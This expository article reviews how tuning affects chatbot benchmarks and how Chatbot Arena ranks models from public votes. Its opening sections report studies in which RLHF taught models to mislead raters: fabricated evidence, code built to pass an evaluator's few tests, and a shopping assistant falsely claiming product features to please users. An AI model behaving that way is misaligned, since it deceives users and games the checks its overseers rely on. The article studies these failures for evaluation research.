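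RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| QuALITY, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
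| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After RLHF, the question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests an evaluator had time to write. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the pre-RLHF program, whose error was easier to find, passed 58.3%. On this evidence, approval rose because of presentation and because training fitted the models to their raters' weaknesses.

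The QuALITY half of the experiment has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the passages short during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. The model being trained could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could only learn to sound correct. Wen and colleagues replied that real raters also lack the time to check long texts and that the restriction was part of the design, but their paper doesn't mention the restriction.

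Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance. They couldn't afford to rerun the other versions. They considered the flaw less extreme in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

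So the experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The human measurements still stand, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat them. Careful people with the text at hand and money at stake accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers after RLHF, and an arena visitor usually has less information and nothing at stake. But the rerun also supports the use of votes, since a reward model trained only on arena preferences raised accuracy by 23 points once it could compare an answer with its source. How reliable a rating is seems to depend a lot on whether the rater can check the answer.

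In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the user can't check the assistant's claims. On a simulated shopping website, the shopper sees only prices and asks the assistant about a feature, such as 5G support. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest item and compared a Llama model before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The share of replies claiming that the item had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the assistant knew it didn't, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information either way. This is a clear example of a model fitting its answers to user approval, but the training rewarded only satisfaction, measured before the shopper could find out whether the claim was true.

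The researchers also tested the model on the same facts with multiple-choice questions, and its answers still largely reflected what it had been given. A benchmark in MMLU's format would therefore have missed most of the damage. This supports the view that benchmarks omit something users care about, although here what they omitted got worse.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tuned five models to sound warmer. Error rates on tasks such as medical advice and factual questions rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Warmth itself may not be the cause. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that tuning on neutral-toned examples also lowers reliability, and they attribute the decline to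 the mismatch between the training text and the test. On either account, a chatbot can become less reliable after tuning even when its benchmark scores hold steady.

### Training on arena data

The 2023 pattern appeared again in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which argued against the arena. The researchers suspected that companies with more access to arena conversations could use them to climb the ranking. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times with the same settings, varying only the share of the training data that came from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction, mathematics, coding and multilingual examples.

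They measured preference on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot of similar size.

| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score hardly changed. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were highly specific to the arena and warned of overfitting. Zheng and colleagues had instead concluded from a similar pattern that MMLU was missing something. The two results alone don't show which conclusion is right.

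Overfitting normally means doing better on familiar material and worse elsewhere. The final MMLU score is 0.6 points below the first, about the standard error of the difference between two such scores. The drop at 30% is larger than chance would easily produce, but it had mostly disappeared by 70%, and each figure comes from a single training run. The scores therefore show little sign of a lasting loss. A knowledge test such as MMLU also would not show wider benefits on open-ended requests. New open-ended prompts from another source would have been a fairer test, as would checking whether the preferred answers were more often correct.

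Fitting is still the most natural explanation, because the training data came from the same source as the test. Arena visitors also repeat one another's prompts, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But learning to handle the requests people actually make is a reasonable aim for a chatbot, and on that view the experiment again shows an ability that MMLU omits. The experiment has one clear advantage over the comparison of LLaMA and Vicuna, which is that all three models were already tuned, so the preference gap can't be due to one model answering and another failing to answer. Changing the mix of training examples was enough to move a model from clearly losing to matching its opponent.

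LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the 112% gain is unproven for Chatbot Arena itself, because Arena-Hard is a static benchmark of 500 items that uses an LLM judge and no human labels. The gain would be worth about 200 points on the arena's scale if human voters shared GPT-4o's preferences.

Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its results correlate at 98.6% with the arena's rankings. That correlation holds across models in general, so it doesn't guarantee that people would also prefer a model whose score rose after training on arena data. Other findings also suggest caution about relying on a single LLM judge. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that such judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports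 results for a set of published models that preference training had improved on other LLM-judged tests. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, all of them scored lower on Arena-Hard than they had before that training.

However, the objection also weakens the case for Arena, because GPT-4 produced the MT-Bench scores in the 2023 table. If an LLM judge is not good enough to show that arena data inflates preference, those scores are weak evidence against MMLU too. The human votes for Vicuna over LLaMA are unaffected. LMArena was better placed than anyone to run a trial with human voters, but it didn't report one. Given the experiment, arena data probably helps a model in the arena, but the size of the effect is unknown.

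### The effect of size, benchmark and format

How much tuning raises a benchmark score depends heavily on the model. When Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on the same mixture of data, MMLU scores rose by 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters, 7.0 at 13 billion, 3.1 at 30 billion and only 0.5 at 65 billion. This pattern may explain why GPT-4's exam average was flat while Vicuna's MMLU score was not, although OpenAI tuned GPT-4 differently. The results also cast doubt on the idea that static benchmarks are inherently flat under tuning. The 65-billion-parameter model gained only half a point on MMLU, but it gained 9 points on a test of school mathematics and lost 3.7 on a set of reasoning tasks.

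Preference training after instruction tuning can leave benchmark scores nearly unchanged, even in very small models. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports that one pass of such training gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama a 62% win rate over its instruction-tuned starting point, with little loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks. LLM judges chose the winners, so this result is also not evidence of what people prefer.

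*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison, covering eight pairs of base and tuned models from 0.6 billion parameters to a trillion. It gave each model twenty attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On Math-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 29.0% to 67.2% but the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 only from 93.8% to 94.2%. On school mathematics, when given eight solved examples, the larger base models did slightly better than their tuned versions. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, six of the eight base models did better.

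The measured gap also depended on the grading program. For Qwen3-14B on Math-500, one program put the base model 10.8 points ahead of the tuned model, and another put it 0.8 points ahead. Much of the apparent drop in accuracy after tuning in that case came from how the program handled the formatting of the answers.

One result goes against the idea that solved examples mainly help base models. When Munjal and colleagues removed the examples from the school mathematics test, the base models' scores held up and the tuned models scored lower, by 32.7 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But they sampled the two kinds of model differently. Each attempt by a base model started with a different first token, which tends to bring out worked reasoning, while the tuned models gave twenty randomly sampled answers. Some of the gap may come from this difference. At least one of the MedCalc figures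 also needs checking, since the base versions of two unrelated 3-billion-parameter models have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

A score that counts any success in twenty attempts also doesn't match what a user sees. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose gets one answer and has no answer key for picking the best of twenty. A base model may well have the right calculation somewhere among its attempts, and tuning may add little to that. Tuning could still help the user by making the right answer come first and in a readable form, but the score would barely reflect that benefit.

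## How an arena turns votes into a ranking

Most of the tuning experiments measured preference with an LLM judge or a fairly small group of paid raters. Chatbot Arena instead has to combine votes from the public into a single ranking, even though many pairs of models rarely appear together.

### From a prompt to a counted vote

When they launched the site, Chiang and colleagues wanted a system that could rank models even when there were too many to test every pair, place a new model after relatively few votes, and put all the models in a single order. Fifty models form 1,225 possible pairs, but pairwise voting can still work at that size because a new model only has to be compared with some of the others.

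The site draws two models at random and suggests no prompt, so that visitors will ask what they want to know. A visitor who can't choose after the first answers can keep chatting with both models before voting. Most don't, and the battles up to January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns.

A visitor can defeat the anonymity by asking the models who made them. Chiang and colleagues at first filtered out conversations containing names such as Claude or OpenAI. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site strengthened this filter in July 2025 with a language model that looks for prompts meant to expose a model's identity. It flags less than 4% of votes. The site also limits the votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts, such as greetings, which removes about 10% of all votes.

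Some voters click more or less at random. To find them, Chiang and colleagues compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models. Suppose the second model had won 9 of 99 earlier battles. A new vote for it gets a p-value of (1 + 9)/(99 + 1) = 0.10, meaning about one ordinary vote in ten would be this unusual. The test then adds up −2 × ln(p) over the person's votes. Ten such votes in a row total 46, well above the ten-vote threshold of 35 at the stricter of the two settings they tried. The test is applied at five random moments in each voter's first hundred votes, so that a manipulator can't plan around it. But it can't detect surprising votes for the first-listed model, because those votes always get a p-value of 1.

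Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 ordinary users and 25 they had hand-picked as anomalous, for instance for entering "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly. They describe this as a true positive rate of about 90%, but that is the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The test caught only 13 of the 25 anomalous users, a true positive rate of 52%. In September 2025 the site began excluding votes by users with statistically anomalous patterns from its rankings.

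### Why the site gave up Elo ratings

For its first seven months Chatbot Arena used the Elo system, which comes from chess. After every battle, the winner takes points from the loser:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning implied by the two current ratings, so beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. K sets how far one battle can move a rating. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces the site's own code, in which K is 4.

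The Elo method gives recent games more weight, which suits an improving chess player much better than a chatbot that stays the same. Suppose two models start level, A wins their first 100 battles and B wins the next 100. Their record is even, but with K at 4, A finishes about 160 points behind. Reversing the order would put A about 160 points ahead.

Real votes arrive in a more mixed order, but Chiang and colleagues still saw ratings move around considerably. They first recomputed the ratings for 1,000 random orderings of the battles, which steadied the ratings but produced error margins that were too wide. In December 2023 they switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. They could do this because the site has the complete history of its battles and most of its models don't change. The switch barely changed the average ratings or the order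 of the models. The main gains were more stable scores and error margins that properly reflected how many votes a model had.

### Fitting the scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the difference between two chatbots' scores determines how often one beats the other. If models A and B have arena scores a and b, then:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-scoring model odds of ten to one. The 400 is a chess convention that only sets the size of a point. Chiang and colleagues (2024) write the same curve as 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two models' scores and a difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 points on the arena's scale.

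A computer finds the scores by maximum likelihood, which means it chooses the scores that make the actual votes as probable as possible. For any set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each vote. The computer adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the scores until the total stops rising. In a simple fit that weights every vote equally, each model's expected number of wins then equals its actual number. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

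In this imaginary example, three models compete in pairs, with 100 battles per pair. A wins 52 battles against B, loses 32 and ties 16. Counting each tie as half a win for each model makes the result 60 wins to 40. The other results below already count ties this way.

| Pair | Result | Win rate in the votes | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 60% | 58.5% |
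| B against C | 60–40 | 60% | 58.5% |
| A against C | 65–35 | 65% | 66.5% |

If B's score is set at 1000, the best fit puts A at 1060 and C at 940. Under the formula, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time. A won only 65% of the votes against C, so the best fit comes close to all three results without matching any exactly.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model would leave them unchanged. An arena score therefore shows how a chatbot compares with the others on the list, not whether it is good, and the scores would stay the same if every model got worse by the same amount.

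Now suppose a new model, D, faces only C and wins 75 battles out of 100. Its score is 1131, which is 191 points above C's. This puts D at the top of the list, with a predicted win rate of 60% against A, a model it has never faced. An arena can place a new model quickly this way, but the placement is reliable only if D's success against C carries over to A.

The number of battles also differs between pairs. If A and C had met 1,000 times with the same 65% result, the extra votes would pull the fit towards that result and shrink the gap between A and C from 119 points to 109. Chiang and colleagues prevent this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would draw that pair. A pair ten times as likely to meet gets a tenth of the weight per vote, so every pair has equal influence.

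In July 2025 the site introduced a revised version that gives more weight to battles between rarely matched models. Arena acknowledges that this widens the error margins, because a few votes on a rare pair can now move a score considerably. Uneven data is a known weakness of the Bradley–Terry model. University of Michigan Engineering's *ai leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, while Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was more consistent.

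### What a gap in points means

The formula converts any gap in arena scores into an expected win rate, counting a tie as half a win for each model. The last column below gives the number of direct battles two models would need for the 95% margin of error to shrink to the size of the gap, assuming no ties.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model | Direct battles needed |
|---|---|---|
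| 2 | 50.3% | about 116,000 |
| 13 | 51.9% | about 2,700 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 45 |

Models far apart in rank can have similar scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of the leaderboard, lists Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh place and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in joint eighteenth for the week of 16–22 November 2026, with 13 points between them. We would expect the seventh-placed model to win about 52 of every hundred battles against the other. Someone choosing a chatbot could reasonably ignore that difference and decide on price or speed.

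### Error margins and ranks

With 100 battles per pair, the 60-point gap between the imaginary models A and B has a 95% margin of error of roughly 55 points. A hundred times as many votes would cut the margin to between 5 and 6 points. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and the margin on a score based on 1,000 votes is about 22 points at best. Leading models usually have far more votes. In early September 2026, according to IT之家, the top two models had scores of 1507 ± 5 from 27,189 votes and 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. These scores are too close to conclude that either model was better.

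The two main ways to compute these margins are bootstrapping and the "sandwich" method. Bootstrapping draws many random samples from the votes, refits the scores each time and measures how much they vary. The sandwich method uses a formula, and its margins remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry curve doesn't fit the votes exactly. Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had chosen the sandwich method because its intervals were narrower in large samples. According to the changelog, however, the leaderboard used bootstrapping until July 2025, when it switched to a formula that gave nearly the same intervals with much less computing.

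The site originally gave statistically indistinguishable models the same rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Strictly, this rule requires wider intervals, likely to contain all the true scores at once, but ordinary intervals are enough to show how it works. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the release of the site's ranking code, includes scores fitted to a set of votes published in July 2025. Some of the top ten appear below, with the ranks the rule would give them.

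| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124.1 | 1117.6–1130.5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1097.9 | 1082.0–1113.8 | 2 |
| o3 | 1079.4 | 1072.9–1085.9 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1074.8 | 1064.6–1085.1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1074.5 | 1067.2–1081.8 | 3 |

The March preview and o3 share second place despite an 18-point gap. The May preview and DeepSeek-R1 are only 0.3 points apart, but the May preview ranks higher because its interval is wider. The old rule resolved uncertainty in each model's favor, so a model with a less certain score could get a better rank.

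In November 2025, Arena (2025) announced a different method. Each model now gets its own rank, based only on its score, and a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. Arena finds the best possible rank with the old rule. For the worst, it counts every other model whose interval extends above the bottom of this model's interval, and adds one. The May preview would be sixth, with a spread from second to at least tenth. The spread makes this method more informative because it shows how far a model might fall as well as rise. But readers who look only at the rank now see a strict order among models that used to be tied.

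### Choosing which models meet

The site can learn more from each vote if it chooses pairs well. In its first week it favoured pairs that the founders expected to be strong, then switched to drawing all pairs equally often. For the 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues designed an adaptive rule. It estimates how much one more vote would shrink the margin of error for each pair, and draws pairs in proportion to that amount:

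√(variance / n) − √(variance / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles the pair has had. An extra vote helps most when a pair has few votes or its results vary a lot. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 past battles is about 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000. The site knows the probability of each draw, so it can weight the votes to keep the ranking fair.

The researchers tested the adaptive rule by simulating votes from scores fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision, random drawing needed 6,800 votes and the adaptive rule needed 4,400. To estimate the scores that determine the ranking, random drawing needed 17,200 votes and the adaptive rule needed 16,400, only about 5% fewer. A new model's score also benefits from votes on other pairs, so it matters less which opponent the model meets next.

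Under the current, simpler policy, publicly available models usually have equal chances of appearing, except that new and leading ones have higher chances. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, says that every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles involve only public models. The other battles can include an unreleased model that a company is testing under a code name. Arena says its weighting keeps scores unbiased however it sets these chances. The weighting does correct for some pairs of models meeting more often than others, but it can't correct for a change in who is voting or what they ask.

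### What the model takes for granted

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each chatbot has a single strength against every opponent and on every kind of prompt. This is a rough approximation. When Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge an earlier GPT-4 against Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics, GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. On the arena's scale, those would be gaps of nearly 600 points and about 23 points. An overall score is therefore an average over whatever mixture of prompts visitors bring, and a user with a different mixture of tasks may need a different ranking. The sandwich margins still hold when the assumption fails, but they describe the uncertainty of that average.

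The method also assumes stable conditions. When Chiang and colleagues stopped using Elo, they also stopped pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4 and found that the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. People may have preferred the older version, or its score may have been higher because it left the site in the summer, so different visitors may have judged it and it had never been compared with the models that arrived later. Chiang and colleagues brought it back to check, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

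Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve programming. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It therefore added a term for each advantage to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the predicted result depends on the difference in scores plus these two terms. Arena estimates the terms and the scores together from the votes. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, works the same way.

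A chain of battles must also connect all the models. If two chatbots had met only each other, the votes would show which was better but not where the pair belonged in the ranking. If only a few votes connected the pair to the other models, its position could be estimated only roughly.

The error margins don't account for a company choosing which version of a model to publish based on its score. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, collects 1,000 votes on each and publishes only the highest score. Luck alone would put that score about 17 points too high on average. Arena allows companies to test several versions before a release, but it marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes come in after the release. This should reduce the effect of luck.

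Statistical tests of real votes can show how badly these assumptions fail. The scores alone can't show this, because the formula produces them from almost any connected set of votes.

### Growth and spread

Chatbot Arena collected 4,700 votes in its first week and about 240,000 by January 2024. In mid-2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Arena is now a company, with annualized revenue of $100 million from a paid evaluation service, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). It ranks models on text, web development, image and video generation, documents and search. Some of its newer rankings rely less on votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists two from July 2026, one for factuality and one based on reward models trained on past votes. A separate leaderboard for agents uses signs that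 their work succeeded or failed.

Other groups have adapted the blind comparison to specialised work, with different voters and material. Copilot Arena shows programmers two code completions inside their own editors, and SciArena collects votes on long, literature-based answers to scientific questions.

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and gave them drafts of literature reviews on topics they knew. The topics came from published surveys, not from voters' own prompts. Each voter made five separate choices, on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness. This design addresses two weaknesses of a general arena: voters who can't judge the subject and votes that don't record a reason. GPT-5.2 ranked highest among the AI systems on coverage, support for claims and structure,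 but Sonar Deep Research ranked above it on suggestions for research.

Zhao and colleagues also entered drafts written by people, which gave the scores a reference point that Arena's chatbot ranking lacks. AI systems won only 208 of 904 decisive contests against the human drafts when judged on overall usefulness. This care limited the arena's size to about 3,000 judgments in total. The researchers then turned the results into a fixed dataset that serves as a static benchmark of preference.

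*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets users upload their own data and compare two complete data analysis reports, each with figures, tables and conclusions. It collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. The user chooses one of the two models, and the site picks the other and hides which is which. This could bias the ranking if people choose a model for the tasks it does best, a problem that random pairing avoids. Sun and colleagues added a small penalty for scores far from the average, to keep scores from becoming extreme when a model has few battles or a lopsided record. Still, each model has only about 340 battles on average, so a typical model's score would have a margin of error of at least 37 points on a scale like Arena's, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

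## Statistical tests of the ranking

Arena has published several large sets of its votes, so outside researchers can check whether one score per model matches the results of individual pairings and how much the ranking depends on a few votes.

### Near-copies of the same model

If one score per model is enough to predict votes, two models' results against other models determine how often one should beat the other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this prediction on 1.8 million votes for 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They expected it to fail for closely related models. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated.

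Llama 3 70B, for example, is a larger version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Based on their results against the same other models, the larger one should win 60.3% of their head-to-head battles, excluding ties. It won 64.7% of 7,797 such battles. On the arena's scale, the indirect results imply a lead of 73 points, while the direct battles imply a lead of 105.

To measure the pattern across all pairs, the researchers multiplied the score gap between related models by a number chosen to best fit the votes. A multiplier of 1 means the pair behaves as the formula predicts. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%.

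| Relation between the two models | Multiplier, ties left out | 95% interval | Multiplier, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.10 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.06 |

The last column matters most for the published scores because they treat ties the same way. Versions of one model tie in 44% of their battles, compared with 35% for unrelated models, so leaving ties out discards many of the votes that make near-copies look equal. With ties included, the multiplier of 1.19 raises a predicted 55% only to 56%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 without ties. Together, these differ from 1 by more than chance would explain, although each is uncertain by itself.

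Economists and psychologists had found the same effect in other choices decades earlier. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same symphony will usually pick the better performance, because how much they like the symphony doesn't affect the choice. If one of the recordings is jazz instead, taste matters much more and the better performance wins less reliably. Two versions of a chatbot also share many habits. A voter who dislikes long introductions will dislike them in both answers, so the vote will depend on the few things that differ.

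The mathematics is fairly simple. Suppose a voter's liking for an answer is the model's score plus a random part that depends on the prompt, the voter and the model's habits. If the random parts of two models have a correlation of ρ, the shared portion cancels out when the voter compares them. The score gap then counts for more, by a factor of

1 / √(1 − ρ)

compared with two models whose random parts are unrelated. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Bakshi and colleagues also measured how alike the models' answers were. In the 2025 votes, pairs with more similar wording had more decisive results, and the family labels then added almost nothing to the predictions. In the older votes the labels still helped. The votes can't show whether the cause is similarity between the answers themselves or differences among voters in how much they like a whole family of models.

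Correcting for all this barely changes the leaderboard. The average model moves 2.2 points and none moves more than 8, mainly because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction also helps little with new models, since a version estimated from the older votes did not detectably improve predictions of winners in the 2025 release.

The misfit matters more to a company deciding whether its new version is better than its old one. Comparing their arena scores makes the versions look slightly more alike than they are. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, this left an error of about 2.5 percentage points in the predicted win rate, however many battles the versions fought against other opponents. About 260 direct battles between the two versions bring the typical error down to 3 points, and more direct battles keep reducing it, with no such lower limit.

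### Results that don't form a single order

A more general test uses loops of three or more models. The score gaps between A and B and between B and C determine the gap between A and C, so if direct battles between A and C give a very different gap, no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which this changes the ranking. With 100 battles per pair and rounded numbers, it works out as follows:

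| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 |
| A against C | 60–40 |
| B against C | 88–12 |

A beats each of the other two models head to head, but B has more wins in total, 128 to A's 120. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry order follows total wins, so the best fit puts B about 20 points above A. An arena score reflects wins over the whole field, although readers may well take it to show which model is most likely to beat any given rival, which here is A.

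To measure how much real votes depart from a single ranking, Xing took 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles, excluded ties, and kept the 74 pairs of models with at least 100 votes each. About 4.2% of the variation in their head-to-head odds did not fit any set of scores. Chance alone would leave 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time, so the misfit is probably real. But it is tiny, because replacing the pairs' actual results with the fitted scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a possible one bit.

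Xing proposes limited attention as the cause. Voters notice some differences between answers easily and miss others, so an even split can mean that two answers are equally good or that the important difference is hard to see. The votes can't confirm this, since mixing prompts and voters can produce the same pattern. Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention should make votes between near-copies less decisive, because near-copies are hard to tell apart. They found that these votes were more decisive. Both mechanisms could still operate on different pairs, but limited attention doesn't explain the family effect.

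Head-to-head results can also form a true circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports one in the arena's votes on questions about images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro more often than not, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Circles like this can arise even when every voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. In a simulation in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of random mixtures of the six possible orders produced a circle. Chance can also produce one when the true win rates are near 50%.

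The circles seem to matter little in practice. In every dataset that Gharat and colleagues examined, one model beat all the others head to head, so there was a clear candidate for "best" even when the models below it formed a circle. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that can represent circles reduced the error in predicting new votes by at most about 0.02%. Static benchmarks can also produce circles unless they report only a single measure. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared models on MMLU by several measures, including accuracy, speed and length of output, and treated each measure as a vote. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one combination of three measures produced a circle.

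### Voters who want different things

Even a perfect fit can hide a large disagreement. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary populations choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second has ten smaller groups with mixed tastes, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c.

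In both populations, 60% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to f, and so on for every pair. The votes therefore look the same, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the same ranking, from a to f. The top three models include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of people like least. More votes of this kind would not reveal the difference, because the populations differ only in which preferences belong to the same person.

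Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test of whether a leaderboard represents its users. The top five models fail if more than a fifth of users prefer the same excluded model to all five, and the top four fail if more than a quarter do. The researchers simulated a population from the 20 largest prompt categories in a set of LMArena votes, treating each category's ranking as the typical preferences of one group of users. When people within a group differed very little, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed at both the top four and the top five. With more variety within groups it failed only at the top five, and with the most variety it passed everywhere. Their own ranking methods passed in every case.

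These failures are fairly mild. The simulation also treats each category of prompt as a separate group of people, whereas the same person may ask for both code and poems. A ranking for one kind of prompt would solve much of the problem for someone with that use in mind. But the imaginary populations show that a reader can't tell from a precise overall score whether most people mildly agree or two camps strongly disagree.

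### Votes that decide first place

The other group of tests takes the formula as given and measures how much the ranking depends on particular votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model comes first. Trying every set is impossible, because there are more than 10^194 ways to remove just 57 votes from a dataset of about 57,000.

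The method estimates each vote's influence. It fits the scores once, then uses calculus to estimate how much the gap between two models would change if any one vote were removed. It removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, refits the scores exactly and checks whether the order has changed. Any reversal it reports is real, but it may miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order. The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for a dataset of around 50,000 votes.

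Surprising votes have the most influence, because a vote pulls on the scores in proportion to the difference between its result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of a win. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up.

The table gives some of the results. The last column shows how many removals are needed to change which models share first place under the site's old rule for shared ranks.

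| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Share | Removals that change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | – |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |

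The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. Without them, it would have passed GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model, for first place. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated both votes as untypical of what users would prefer. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, suggests in MIT News' *Study* that voters behind such results may have clicked the wrong answer, not paid attention or not known which was better.

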